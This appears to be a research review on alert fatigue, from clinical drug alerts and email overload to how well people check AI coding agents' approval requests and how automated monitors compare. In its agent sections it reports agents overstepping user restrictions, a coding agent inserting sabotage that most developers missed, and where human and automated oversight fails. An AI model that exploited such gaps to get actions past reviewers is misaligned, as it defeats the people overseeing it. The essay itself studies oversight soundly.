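Medical software gives doctors warnings about drug interactions and reminders about vaccinations or tests. Doctors override most drug warnings. An influential review cited in *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue* (Ancker, Edwards and colleagues, 2017) found override rates of 49% to 96%. Many researchers attribute this to alert fatigue, in which people respond less to alerts after receiving many, most of them unimportant. Ancker and colleagues tested two explanations for alert fatigue. One is overload, in which clinicians receive too much information to pick out what matters. The other is desensitisation, or habituation, in which they respond less and less to a signal that is repeated without consequence.

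One study used three and a half years of records from 112 doctors and nurse practitioners at a network of health centres in and around New York City. The records contained 1,266,325 reminders and 326,203 drug alerts. The typical clinician accepted about 19% of reminders and almost no drug alerts. For each additional reminder they received per visit on average, clinicians were 30% less likely to accept any given one. Acceptance also fell by 10% for each five-point rise in the percentage of reminders that repeated an earlier one to the same clinician about the same patient in the same year. Total workload, measured by patients and visits per year, made no detectable difference.

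Limited time, rather than reduced attention, could explain the 30% figure, because acting on a reminder takes time and a visit has room for only so many tasks. The median clinician received 3.2 reminders per visit. If such a clinician always acted on the same number, one more reminder would lower the acceptance rate by 24%, which is within the study's margin of error (18% to 40%). The result for total work also does not show that time pressure is harmless, because a doctor who works two days a week sees few patients in a year but may be just as rushed with each one.

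The test of desensitisation was much smaller, because only six new reminders had enough data. Acceptance of one, for flu vaccination in older people, peaked early and then fell, but many of these patients had probably had the vaccine elsewhere by late in the season. Ancker and colleagues also cite an earlier study in which responses to alerts about clinical trials fell from about 50% to 35% over 36 weeks. But *Analyzing the impact of pharmacogenomics-guided nonsteroidal anti-inflammatory drug alerts in clinical practice* (2025) found no clear trend over five years in responses to an alert for patients whose genes affect how they process certain painkillers. Clinicians overrode it 40% of the time in 2020, 34% in 2022 and 40% in 2024. These yearly averages could hide habituation in individuals if new staff kept joining.

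The painkiller study also suggests that clinicians were using what they knew about the patient. They overrode 60% of the alerts for patients who had taken this type of painkiller before. The study's figures imply that they overrode only about 4% of the alerts for other patients. If a patient has taken a drug before without trouble, that is some evidence that it is safe, but the study does not show how many of the overrides were right.

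Doctors may also override an alert because they plan to deal with the problem later. *User Actions within a Clinical Decision Support Alert* (2025) examined an alert about blood pressure in patients with kidney disease, which doctors overrode in 742 of 1,243 cases. Their most common reasons were that they would measure the pressure again, review the chart or talk to the patient. An override rate, like the approval rate for agents, does not by itself measure how well people check.

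Alerts take up little working time. *Qualitative Study of Inpatient Hospital Medicine Interruptive Alerts and Clinical Decision Support* (2026) cites a health system with 53,106 interruptive alerts a month on its wards, which took clinicians about 71 hours in total, or less than five seconds each. The interruption and what people learn to do in response probably do more harm than the lost time. *Wearable Electronic Monitoring of Vital Signs in Hospitalised Adults* (2026) reviewed 48 studies of alerts from devices that patients wear. The effects were mainly negative in 30 studies and positive in 14, and in some cases staff had deliberately disabled the alarms.

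### Why ignoring alarms can be reasonable

Even an accurate alarm gives mostly false alerts when the thing it detects is rare. Suppose an alarm in a security operations centre, where analysts watch a company's computers for intrusions, goes off for 99% of attacks and 1% of harmless events. If one event in 1,000 is an attack, then 100,000 events include 100 attacks and 99,900 harmless events. The alarm goes off for 99 of the attacks and 999 of the harmless events, so only 99 of its 1,098 alerts, or about 9%, are real.

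In general, if b is the share of events that are attacks, d the share of attacks that set off the alarm and f the share of harmless events that do so, then

chance that an alarm is real = db/(db + f(1 − b)).

Catching every attack would raise the share of alarms that are real attacks only from 9.0% to 9.1%. Cutting false alarms from 1% to 0.1% of harmless events would raise it to about 50%. A designer who wants analysts to take alarms seriously should therefore reduce false alarms first, provided the system does not then miss many more attacks.

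If each investigation takes ten minutes, 1,098 alarms take 183 hours, or about 111 minutes for each real attack. Investigating them is worthwhile if missing an average attack would do more harm than losing 111 minutes of the analyst's time. Missing a serious break-in clearly would, but missing a minor nuisance might not.

A repeated alarm gives the analyst even less information. If the analyst investigates the first alarm with a check that detects 95% of real attacks and finds nothing, the chance that the event is an attack falls from 9% to about 0.5%. A second alarm about the same event, based on the same evidence, does not raise that chance. Clinicians who ignore a repeated reminder may be reasoning similarly.

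Approval requests can be less informative than this alarm. If an agent asks before every action and one action in 1,000 is dangerous, the user learns nothing from being asked, and each request has only a 0.1% chance of being dangerous. At ten seconds per check, even a user who made no mistakes would spend almost three hours for each dangerous action caught. That is a good use of time if the action would delete a company's database, but not if it would delete a file that takes a minute to restore. The user also may not be the person who bears the loss, so skipping the checks could be reasonable for a developer but bad for the company's customers.

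### Four explanations for poor checking

Discussions of alert fatigue often merge four mechanisms that call for different remedies.

| Mechanism | What makes checking worse | What should improve it |
|---|---|---|
| Too little time | A longer queue or a tighter deadline | Fewer items or more reviewers |
| Habituation | Many similar requests without consequences, even on a quiet day | A break, or a request that looks different |
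| Justified distrust of alerts | A low share of requests that matter | Removing the requests that don't matter |
| Excessive trust in the system | A long run of steady performance, especially alongside other work | Seeing the system fail, or having fewer other tasks |

If lack of time is the problem, people who check agents should catch more as soon as their queue shrinks and do better on the same items when nobody is waiting. Bartolucci and Vivo's reviewers behave this way, checking less as the penalty for delay rises. The clinical records don't test this explanation well because they contain no measure of how rushed each visit was.

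If users habituate to approval requests, the hundredth of the day will get less attention than the tenth, even if both are equally risky and the user has plenty of time. *Identifying false-positive drug allergy alerts based on drug tolerance assertions* (2026) describes how clinicians who see many false alerts can start to override alerts automatically and miss the true ones too. Missing true alerts distinguishes this habit from sensible selection of which alerts to override.

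People who distrust alerts for good reason should be more selective. They would quickly approve routine requests to read a file but take longer over requests to delete something. The override rates in the painkiller study fit this pattern, and so do Claude Code users, who reject far more plans than permission prompts. Such people may not feel tired of alerts. *Experiences of Alert Fatigue and Its Contributing Factors in Hospitals* (2026) quotes a participant who said of an unhelpful system that "we don't rely on those alerts, so there's no fatigue involved". Distrust still does harm if dangerous requests look just like routine ones.

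Cutting the number of requests is least likely to help when the cause of poor checking is excessive trust. A user who receives three requests a day from an agent that has worked well for months may approve all three without reading them. This suggests that checking could get worse as agents get better. A better agent also makes fewer mistakes for people to miss, so the harm may not grow. It does grow if people's attention falls faster than the agent's error rate, or if they start giving the agent riskier work.

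People who distrust an ordinary alarm ignore it when it sounds, while people who trust it too much assume that all is well when it is silent. With approval requests, distrust and excessive trust both lead people to click "approve" quickly, either because the request seems pointless or because the agent seems reliable. Researchers can't distinguish the two from an approval log. They would have to vary the number of requests, the quality of the requests and the agent's record separately, and measure how many of the dangerous requests planted among them people catch.

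### Where the comparison with agents fails

Users of agents have a stronger reason to click without reading than people who get passive reminders. A nurse can ignore an alarm and carry on working, but ignoring an agent's permission request halts the task until the user responds, so approving is the easiest way to get on with the work.

Blocking can also help because it guarantees that somebody responds before anything happens. *Effectiveness of the Prospective Prescription Review System in Reducing Irrational Prescriptions* (2026) reports on a hospital whose software gave alerts at three levels. The system intercepted 96.9% of prescriptions with an alert at the mandatory level, 54.2% at the warning level and 1% at the reminder level. The mandatory alerts may also have concerned more serious errors, which could explain part of the difference. Requiring a response also does not ensure that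 clinicians consider the alert carefully. The drug alerts in the study by Ancker and colleagues interrupted clinicians too, and clinicians accepted fewer than 1% of them.

Drug alerts also differ from approval requests in whose decision is under review. A drug alert warns about a decision the doctor has just made, often using facts that the software lacks. An approval request concerns the agent's decision, and the agent may have read files that the user has never opened. Users therefore have less reason than doctors to be confident when they click through, unless they look at what the agent is about to do.

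Unlike a warning light, an agent can also explain its decisions. Bainbridge wanted operators to be able to trace how a computer had reached a decision so that they could see where they disagreed. A user can ask an agent why it wants to delete a folder and what depends on it. But the answer takes time to read, and it comes from the system the user is supposed to be checking. If the agent is wrong about what the folder is for, its explanation may repeat the mistake convincingly, and the user would have to look in the folder to find out.

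## Research on email and message volume

An alert usually ends when somebody responds to it, but a message can start an exchange. Counting the messages an agent sends to people can therefore underestimate the work the agent creates.

### How replies multiply

Suppose an agent sends N messages, recipients answer a share r of them, and each answer leads on average to s further answers. The first round brings N·r replies, the second N·r·s, the third N·r·s², and so on. If s is below 1, these add up to

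replies people write = N·r/(1 − s).

If 10% of 200 messages get a reply, and each round of replies leads to half as many in the next, there will be 20 replies, then 10, then 5, and so on, for a total of 40. Reading may take longer than writing. If each of the 200 recipients spends 30 seconds reading the original message, they spend 100 minutes in total, while writing 40 replies at two minutes each takes 80 minutes.

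The total grows very quickly as s approaches 1:

| Further answers per answer (s) | Replies to 200 messages when r = 0.1 |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 40 |
| 0.8 | 100 |
| 0.9 | 200 |
| 0.99 | 2,000 |

When s is 1 or more, the sum has no limit, and the exchange continues until people lose patience or settle the matter. Between two people, s can't exceed 1 if each message gets at most one answer. But s can exceed 1 in a group, because several people may answer a reply sent to everyone.

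The formula assumes that people write on both sides. In a two-way exchange with s = 0.5, the recipients write about 27 of the 40 replies and the agent's user writes 13. If the agent instead answers every message for the user, and recipients still answer half of what it sends, the recipients write 40 replies. The user writes 13 fewer replies and the recipients write 13 more, but a firm that looked only at the user's inbox would count this as a saving.

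*Evolution of Conversations in the Age of Email Overload* (Kooti, Aiello and colleagues, 2015) gives a rough idea of s for ordinary email. Among pairs of people who wrote to each other regularly, the average thread had 3.76 emails, or 2.76 replies. That implies an s of at least 0.64, which would turn 20 first answers into about 55 replies. Strangers who get an unexpected enquiry from an agent would probably stop replying sooner. The median thread had only two emails, so a minority of long threads raises the average considerably.

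### How people deal with more mail

Kooti and colleagues examined how people respond as their inboxes fill, using 16 billion emails that 2 million Yahoo Mail users sent or received over several months. People answered about 25% of their emails on days when few arrived, but fewer than 5% on days when about 100 did. They wrote more replies on busy days, but not enough to keep up with the extra mail.

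Many of these emails were advertisements or receipts that needed no answer, so the share answered could have fallen simply because busy inboxes contain more junk. But the share still fell when the researchers counted only mail from people with whom the user had corresponded.

Replies also became shorter and, more surprisingly, faster. In queueing models, where every item waits its turn, delays grow as more work arrives, but email users can ignore messages. The researchers could measure delay only for emails that got an answer. They suggest that people who check often tend to answer whatever has just arrived. The average delay can then fall even as more messages go unanswered.

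Younger users coped by writing shorter, quicker replies, and teenagers kept answering a roughly constant share of their mail. Older users changed the length and speed of their replies less but answered a smaller share.

In the formula, r falls as N rises, so an agent that sends twice as many messages should get less than twice as many replies. However, recipients may ignore other people's email in order to answer the agent's, and the formula doesn't include that effect.

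The study is observational, so people who get 100 emails a day may differ in other ways from those who get ten. It also covers a consumer email service, where ignoring a message usually matters less than it would at work. The researchers had no measure of which emails deserved an answer, so a person who ignores 95 emails out of 100 may be handling the inbox well.

### Interruption and stress

Message volume is only part of the burden, because people also have to stop what they are doing to look at messages. In *Checking email less frequently reduces stress*, Kushlev and Dunn (2015) asked 124 adults to check their email three times a day for one week and as often as they could for another, in random order. Participants reported checking about five times a day in the limited week and 13 in the other. They received about 16 emails a day and answered five or six in both weeks, so the experiment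 changed how often they were interrupted but left the volume much the same.

Daily stress averaged 1.46 in the limited week and 1.55 in the unlimited week, on a scale from 0 to 4. Kushlev and Dunn report a standardised effect of 0.37, but the 0.09-point gap is about a sixth of the typical spread between participants. Participants also felt less distracted by email in the limited week. They did not feel more productive, and when they looked back on each week as a whole, they rated the two as equally stressful. Kushlev and Dunn tested many outcomes and acknowledge that the stress result could be due to chance. Two-thirds of the participants were students, and the recruitment notices were addressed to people who sometimes felt overwhelmed by email.

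Two earlier studies by Gloria Mark and colleagues, summarised by Kushlev and Dunn, found similar effects. In a 2008 laboratory experiment, people who were frequently interrupted by instant messages reported more stress and frustration with their main task. In 2012 the researchers monitored 13 workers for three normal days and then for five days without new email. Without it, the workers switched between tasks less often and their heart rates indicated less stress. However, the 2012 study had no comparison group, and cutting off email also cut off any work that would have arrived by email.

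People who supervise agents can't always protect themselves by checking messages less often. Someone who looked at approval requests only three times a day would have fewer interruptions, but the agent could be idle for hours.

### AI drafts in clinicians' inboxes

Hospitals provide the closest test of whether AI relieves an overloaded inbox. Many let patients message their care team through a website called a patient portal, and these messages increased by 157% during the COVID-19 pandemic. Epic, which makes medical records software, added a feature that drafts a reply to each message. The clinician can start from the draft or a blank page, and always sends the reply themselves. These tools draft one reply at a time and do not act alone, so they are a more direct test of how people check AI output than of agents.

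*AI-Generated Draft Replies Integrated Into Health Records and Physicians' Electronic Communication* (Tai-Seale, Baxter and colleagues, 2024) reports an early randomised test at UC San Diego in 2023. In the test, 25 volunteer doctors received AI drafts immediately and another 27 received them three weeks later. The study also compared these volunteers with 70 doctors who had not volunteered. Across 10,679 replies, the drafts increased reading time by 21.8% (with a margin of error from 5% to 41%) and made replies 17.9% longer. Writing time fell by 5.9%, but this could be due to chance.

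These effects amount to only a few seconds per message. Before the pilot, doctors typically spent about 26 seconds reading a message and 70 writing the reply, so they would have spent about six seconds more on reading and four fewer on writing. The software counted all the time before the doctor clicked a reply button as reading, and the draft was already on the screen by then, so the extra seconds probably went to checking it. In one published example, a draft mentioned an X-ray or physical therapy as possibilities for a sore elbow. The doctor kept only the first sentence and told the patient that an examination should come before any X-ray.

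Garcia, Ma and colleagues (2024), in *Artificial Intelligence–Generated Draft Replies to Patient Inbox Messages*, followed 162 clinicians at Stanford for five weeks and compared them with their own earlier records. On average, clinicians used 20% of the AI drafts available when they replied. Their reading and writing times did not change significantly, but their mental workload score fell from 61 to 47 out of 100, and their exhaustion score fell from 1.95 to 1.62 on a scale from 0 to 4.

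This relief is hard to interpret. A draft may spare a tired clinician the effort of starting a reply, a benefit that would not show up in time records. But only 73 clinicians completed both surveys, and without a comparison group the researchers could not rule out a quieter month or enthusiasm for a new tool as the cause. If the relief is real, it may improve oversight because less exhausted clinicians may check drafts more carefully, but Garcia and colleagues did not test this.

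Later deployments show how automatic drafting tools can give staff more to read. *Utilization of Generative AI-drafted Responses for Managing Patient-Provider Communication* (2025) examined the records of 75 staff at a New York health system over about ten months. The software drafted a reply to every message, including the 80% that nobody answered. There were more than 55,000 messages, according to NYU's *New research reveals uptake of AI-powered messaging in healthcare settings*, so about 44,000 drafts could not have been used. Staff used 19.4% of drafts. If that figure refers only to messages that got a reply, they used about one in 26 of all drafts. Patients got answers 6.76% sooner, although staff took slightly more steps to send them.

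*How Much Would a Clinician Edit This Draft?* (Seegmiller, Gatto and colleagues, 2026) estimated how much editing AI-drafted replies would need. Paid clinicians wrote careful replies to 300 real messages, and the study measured how much of each reply was already in an AI draft and how much of the draft the clinician would have to delete. With basic instructions, drafts from three small models contained 26% of the clinicians' content on average, but only 7% of the draft content was worth keeping. Training the models on 144,000 past exchanges raised the share worth keeping to 15% but lowered the share of the clinicians' content in the drafts to 16%, so clinicians would have less to delete but more to add.

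These scores probably exaggerate the editing, because a clinician may happily send a draft that differs from what they would have written. The models were also much smaller than the best available. The team has not yet studied how long doctors spend editing, according to Dartmouth's *AI Mistakes Can Cost Doctors Time When Writing to Patients* (2026). In October 2026, *Retrospective Comparison of Radiation Oncology Patient Message Responses* (2026) reported that drafts from two models managed by a hospital seemed to need less editing than Epic's. Clinicians judged the effort for 51 selected messages, but nobody timed the editing.

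Drafts can also affect how many messages follow. Seegmiller and colleagues found that models were particularly poor at asking patients for more information. *Use of a Medical Communication Framework* found shortcomings in information gathering in 37% of the AI replies to 139 general messages. If a draft leaves out a question whose answer the doctor later needs, somebody has to write again, which raises s. The San Diego trial showed no consistent change in the number of replies. The first group of doctors sent about 11% more in the three weeks after they got the drafts, and the second group sent about 4% fewer.

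Wider research also shows that clinicians feel more relief than the records can confirm. *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals* covers 35 studies of AI drafts from 2023 to 2025 and finds low use, longer messages and inconsistent time savings. *Trusted but Not Fully Verified*, a survey of health professionals, covers AI for clinical documents more generally. Users thought it saved them about 26 minutes a day, but their documentation burden did not differ significantly from that of similar non-users. Checking and editing may have absorbed part of the saving, but other causes are possible because a survey can't show what the users' burden would have been without AI.

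### Does the total volume rise?

Outside medicine, the best evidence on total volume comes from office software. *Adoption of Generative AI in the Workplace* (Counts, 2026) used Microsoft 365 records from several large international companies to compare changes in activity between people who adopted AI and people who had not (a difference-in-differences analysis). Those who used AI more than 100 times in 20 weeks, about once a working day, increased their communication actions by 7.1%. Their productivity actions, such as creating content in Word, rose by 21.2%.

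They also read and organised less email. Since total communication rose, other kinds must have risen by more than 7%. Counts sees a possible reduction in information overload, which may be right for the people who use AI. But data on their own actions doesn't measure how much extra reading they gave their colleagues. Heavy users' jobs may also have been getting busier anyway.

AI can also prevent messages. *Report warns employees are increasingly asking AI questions* (Hale, 2026) describes workers who ask AI questions they used to ask colleagues. Each such question saves a colleague an interruption if the answer is good enough that nobody has to ask again.

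None of this research measures the effect of agents that send and answer workplace messages by themselves. A firm could measure it by giving such agents to some teams first and counting messages, replies and reading time for everyone those teams write to, inside and outside the firm. If it left out the recipients, it would miss the unsolicited email that agents have begun sending to outsiders.

### Selective answers and missed errors

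Email research shows fairly convincingly that people who receive more messages answer a smaller share of them and write shorter replies. Researchers have seldom measured whether people still notice the important ones, which matters most for oversight. The share of AI-drafted replies that clinicians use is as ambiguous as an approval rate, because a doctor who ignores 80% of the drafts may have found them poor or may never have read them.

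*A systematic review of early evidence on generative AI* (Hu, Guo and colleagues, 2025) describes one hospital study in which clinicians used 17.5% of drafts overall and sent only 2.6% with little or no editing. This is reassuring, but if both figures are shares of all drafts, clinicians sent about one in seven of the drafts they used almost unchanged, possibly because those drafts were good.

In another study in the review, doctors judged that about 7% of AI drafts for 100 invented cancer patients carried a risk of severe harm or death. If a clinic used 1,000 drafts of that quality, about 70 would carry that risk. Clinicians who caught 95% of them would miss three or four, and clinicians who caught half would miss 35. Reading times, reply lengths and satisfaction scores could look the same in both cases. Clinicians probably reject the worst drafts at a glance, which would make the ones they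 use safer, but only a test with known errors could show by how much.

An agent's mistakes are harder to notice when it decides which messages a person sees. A clinician can compare a drafted reply with the patient's message, but someone whose agent hides an important email won't know until the sender complains, unless they regularly read some of the mail the agent has set aside. In *Blame My AI Agent*, a technology writer's account of handing over his inbox, Siegler (2026) predicts that "my AI agent didn't flag this" will become a common excuse.

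## Experiments on approving agents' actions

In a 2026 test, Anthropic planted one dangerous command among the approval requests in each person's session with its coding agent and counted how many people refused it.

### One dangerous command per session

Anthropic hired 1,053 testers through a research vendor for a coding study in a specially built test environment. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not that the study was about approvals. Partway through each session, the text of one permission prompt changed to show a clearly dangerous command, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. The command never ran, even if the tester approved it.

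Testers refused 143 of the 1,053 commands, a detection rate of 13.6%. Auto mode, in which a second AI model checks each action, blocked 937 of the same commands (89%). It blocked 800 that testers had approved, while testers refused only six that it allowed. The other numbers follow by subtraction:

| | Auto mode blocked | Auto mode allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester refused | 137 | 6 | 143 |
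| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

A system that required approval from both the tester and auto mode would have stopped 943 commands, or 89.6%, about 0.6 percentage points more than auto mode alone. Testers caught six of the 116 commands that auto mode missed. They would have caught about 16 if their mistakes had been unrelated to auto mode's. Those 116 commands may have looked more innocent to everyone. A better reviewer could add much more than these testers did. One who caught half of auto mode's misses would have raised detection to about 94%.

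### How much of the failure was fatigue?

Early in a session, Anthropic's testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands. After 50 or more prompts they refused about 5%, while auto mode's rate stayed flat. The drop looks like habituation, but it explains few of the misses. If every tester had kept refusing at the early rate, they would have caught about 179 commands instead of 143, and still missed about 874 instead of 910. The simulated reviewer in *Oversight Has a Capacity* starts out perfect and gets worse with simulated fatigue, whereas Anthropic's testers missed about five out of six dangerous commands from the start.

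Some testers may have clicked by reflex from the first prompt of the study because they had already approved thousands at work. Others may not have understood the command. Anthropic's announcement calls the testers "paid developers" in a chart and professional testers in the text, so their experience with such commands is unclear.

The decline from 17% to 5% is uncertain because Anthropic does not say whether it randomised the position of the dangerous prompt. If the prompt appeared after a set number of minutes, a tester who had already answered 50 prompts would be a faster clicker than one who had answered ten, and might have done worse at any point in the session. Randomising the position would reduce this problem, though only people with long sessions could reach a late one.

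Testers also had less reason to read the prompt than a developer whose own files are at risk. They were working on somebody else's code in an environment built for the study, so they could reasonably assume that nothing they approved would do lasting damage. However, people often take extra care when they know somebody is evaluating them. The low stakes probably reduced the detection rate, but the study can't show by how much.

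A detection rate also means little without the share of harmless actions blocked, since a check that blocked everything would score 100%. Anthropic does not report this share for the study, but its earlier post *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that the check blocked 0.4% of harmless actions in a sample of 10,000 real actions by employees' agents. Auto mode therefore probably did not reach 89% by blocking almost everything. Even at a 0.4% rate, though, a session with 50 harmless commands would have about a one-in-five chance of a mistaken block. The same post reports that auto mode missed 17% of 52 real cases in which an agent had overstepped, and advises against using it to replace careful human review of high-stakes infrastructure.

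Anthropic, which sells Claude Code and built the check being compared with people, published the study to explain why it was making auto mode the default. The announcement does not list the dangerous commands. If they resembled the kinds of action the check is instructed to block, 89% would overstate how well it handles unfamiliar dangers. The human result is harder to attribute to the choice of commands, because clearly dangerous ones should have been easy to spot. *ParallelPilot* (Long, Shi and colleagues, 2026) cites another experiment, with more than 100 developers, in which 94% failed to notice sabotage that a coding agent had inserted. Even when a monitor displayed explicit warnings, 56% accepted the malicious code.

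### Approvals in everyday use

The 97% approval rate for Claude Code's permission prompts covers only the prompts that users still see. According to Anthropic, about half of active command-line users in June 2026 had written rules that let some shell commands run without asking. Many of these rules allow, for example, any Python program to run, which in practice allows almost anything. About 62% of users had at some point bypassed permissions or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, and 25% of interactive sessions started with permission checks bypassed.

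People who switch off approval prompts may be sensibly removing interruptions, or they may be worn out. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, warns that repeated approval may reflect fatigue rather than preference. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) found that automatic approval contributed to 80 of 290 reported incidents involving agents and files. Those reports can't show how risky automatic approval is, because nobody counted the sessions in which it caused no trouble.

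Users who stop reviewing every prompt can still supervise the agent. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products*, which gives an older approval figure of 93%, reports that experienced users auto-approve about twice as often as new ones but also interrupt the agent more often while it works. This may be a better use of their attention, provided they notice mistakes in time to prevent harm such as a deletion.

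Anthropic also used a model to look for harm in sessions that its safety systems had flagged in May and June 2026. The model looked for harmful actions that the user had not explicitly requested and that were at least as serious as deleting rows from a live database. It found them in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. These sessions were real work, so they avoid the problem of low stakes. But people may prefer manual approval when they work on sensitive systems, where mistakes do more damage. The percentages also depend on what the safety systems flag, so more false alarms about auto mode sessions would lower auto mode's percentage without making it safer.

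### A game in which players expect threats

People did much better than Anthropic's testers in a public browser game where they approved or refused a coding agent's commands against the clock. scalex.dev's *Humans missed 1 in 3 threats approving AI agent commands* analyses about 409,000 decisions from more than 40,000 plays. The average player caught two-thirds of the threats. The gap is even wider for comparable commands. Players caught 88% of the obviously destructive ones, while Anthropic's testers caught 13.6% of "clearly dangerous" ones.

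Much of this could be because the players expected threats. About 34% of the commands in the game were threats, and the players knew their job was to find them. Suppose a command has an odd feature that is ten times as common in dangerous commands as in harmless ones. The command would have an 84% chance of being dangerous in the game. If only one command in 50 were dangerous, the chance would be 17%, and if one in 1,000 were, 1%. So a player who refuses the command and a developer who approves it could both be judging it correctly.

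That reasoning doesn't justify approving a command that wipes a disk. If a command is 10,000 times as common among dangerous actions as among harmless ones, it is probably dangerous even if only one action in 1,000 is. Anyone who read and understood it should refuse. Expecting danger therefore probably also makes people more likely to read the prompt in the first place.

The game also differed from the study in other ways. Players only judged commands, whereas the testers were working on a coding task. A wrong answer lost players points and froze the game for a few seconds, so they learned from their mistakes. Many found the game through Hacker News, a forum popular with programmers, and chose to play. In the image searches described earlier, rarity alone raised misses from 7% to 30% among people who knew what they were looking for. The gap between the game and the study is much larger, so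 rarity probably doesn't explain all of it. Researchers could separate these causes by giving people the same commands and randomly varying how many are dangerous and whether anyone warns them.

Some players had high detection rates because they refused too many commands. About 35% of players caught every threat, but only 21% did so while blocking no more than a fifth of the safe commands. Players refused a routine command to clear old build files 45% of the time, and a developer who refused routine commands that often would get little work done with the agent.

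Each play had only about ten decisions, too few to say much about fatigue. Players missed fewer threats after the first couple of commands and more towards the end, but by then they were also running out of time.

### What the request shows

The threat players missed most often in the game was `npm run analyze`, which 65% of them approved. The command runs a script stored in the project. The log just above the prompt showed that this script would send data to an outside server, but these players did not connect that to the request.

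*Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) finds that most approval prompts in working products show a raw command on a single line, the format that gives people the least information. Plans and previews of file changes give the most. This may be one reason Claude Code users reject 39% of plans but only 3% of permission prompts. However, plans also come up less often, so these rates can't separate the effect of a request's content from the effect of the number of requests.

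Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026), in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, kept the number fixed and varied the content. They had 80 unpaid volunteers judge 12 requests each, half of which broke a restriction that the user had set. In one example, the user tells an agent to send an auditor summary totals only. The agent builds a file from the raw invoices and then asks to send it to the auditor. The recipient is allowed and the file name looks normal, so nothing in the request reveals the problem. Twenty people used each of four interfaces:

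| What people saw | Unsafe requests approved | Safe requests approved | Median time per request |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description of the action | 55% | 92% | 16 seconds |
| The exact details of the action | 43% | 90% | 23 seconds |
| Details, the user's restriction and a full log | 33% | 88% | 39 seconds |
| The same facts, with the combined consequence stated | 24% | 86% | 33 seconds |

From the first interface to the last, approvals of unsafe requests fell by 31 points and approvals of safe ones by only six, so participants were getting better at telling the two apart, not just refusing more. Most of the gain came from giving them more information. The last step, which reorganised the same facts, cut unsafe approvals by a further eight points, but this could be due to chance. The analysis was exploratory, and half the requests were unsafe, which gave participants good reason to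 stay suspicious.

Better requests also took twice as long to answer. At the median times, answering 100 requests would take 27 minutes with the short description and 55 minutes with the consequence stated. A company that improved its requests without reducing their number would add to its users' workload, and more users might turn the requests off.

*Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) reports an experiment that bears on whether fewer prompts would make people more careful. It compared three permission systems, using 113 American adults who did not work in software. Participants supervised a simulated assistant through 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had asked for, such as reading bank transactions or buying a $25 airport lounge pass. One group had to approve or refuse every action. For a second group, a model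 let eight actions through and left the other ten for participants to decide, including all seven that went too far. The prompts were worded the same way for both groups.

The people who answered 18 prompts blocked 59.6% of the overstepping actions, and those who answered ten blocked 53.9%, so the group with fewer prompts did no better. But 18 short prompts may not tire anyone, and the people who answered ten may have trusted a system that was already filtering actions for them.

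A third group set standing rules of "allow", "ask" or "never" for four kinds of action. They chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules and then saw 10.9 prompts on average. When the assistant asked about an overstepping action, they approved it 67% of the time, compared with 40% in the group that decided on everything. Part of the gap could arise because the most cautious people chose "never" and so didn't see the prompt. Even counting those automatic blocks, though, the third group stopped only about 40% of the overstepping actions. Yan's data don't show why, but setting the rules may have made people feel that they had already dealt with the risk. All three groups reported a similarly strong sense of control.

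Across these experiments, detection was lowest where danger was rarest:

| Experiment | Share of requests that people should refuse | Detection rate |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's testers | One per session | 14% |
| The game on scalex.dev | 34% | About 67% |
| Yan, people asked about every action | 39% | 60% |
| Hossain and colleagues, short description | 50% | 45% |

The experiments also used different people, tasks and dangers. For instance, some of the actions Yan counted as overstepping were not obviously unwelcome. Of the 34 people who had to decide on every action, 30 let the assistant phone the airport to confirm a flight. In the experiment by Hossain and colleagues, the information shown in the request made a clear difference. Yan's experiment can't isolate the effect of the number of prompts, because the three systems differed in other ways. Neither experiment tested people who answer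 hundreds of requests a day.

Asking for approval at the right moment can help. In *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents* (2025), 22 people did eight web tasks themselves and watched recordings of OpenAI's agent Operator doing eight others. The websites used tricks such as boxes ticked in advance. In 10 of the 16 tasks, people avoided the trick more often when overseeing the agent than when working alone. They avoided it equally often in four tasks and less often in two. Overseers almost always examined an action when the agent stopped before something important, such as placing an order. Some of the improvement came from the agent, which was good at avoiding tricks by itself. However, overseers noticed fewer tricks than people working alone, because they concentrated on whatever the agent had selected.

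### Checking results and supervising several agents

Approving a command takes seconds, but checking finished work takes longer and can fail even when people try. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) gave 36 people six short programming tasks each to do with a coding agent. In two of the tasks, the agent's code had a hidden defect that passed the automatic checks. The researchers had told participants that these checks covered only basic functions. Participants fixed 28 of 71 defects (39%).

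People relied on the automatic checks alone in only six of the 43 cases where a defect remained. In 23 cases they made a general check, such as rerunning the example they had been given or asking the agent to look over its own code. In five they tested for a different problem, in another five they produced evidence of the defect but misread it, and in four they recognised it but failed to fix it. One program that kept a running total of a customer's charges ignored refunds. Anyone who thought to enter a charge and an equal refund would have seen the mistake, because the total should have been zero.

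Giving reviewers fewer items would not help those who don't know what to test. Skill did seem to help, though the groups were small. The six beginners fixed 17% of the hidden defects, and the seven advanced programmers fixed 57%. Experience with AI agents made no detectable difference. In 34 of the 43 failures, people rated their confidence in the code four or five out of five, so asking reviewers how sure they were would not have exposed most of the errors.

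Detection improved during the session, from 28% in the first three tasks to 51% in the last three. Between the two rounds, the researchers showed participants which of their solutions had failed. Anthropic's testers, who got worse over time, had no reason to think they had missed anything. An obvious failure may also make people more careful, but only briefly. Participants fixed 12 of 24 hidden defects that came in the task right after an obvious failure, but only one of 11 when a task with correct code came in between. The second figure comes from only six people.

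*Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies by researchers at Microsoft and the University of Washington. In the first, 12 people supervised an agent that used a web browser for three tasks simultaneously. Of the 31 attempts that ran to completion, 16 ended with a wrong result. One participant believed an entry in the agent's log that it had put three items in a shopping cart, but the cart held two. The researchers then designed a display that showed the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. Another 12 people found errors faster with it, but their accuracy did not meaningfully improve, and they were more confident in the agent when they missed an error.

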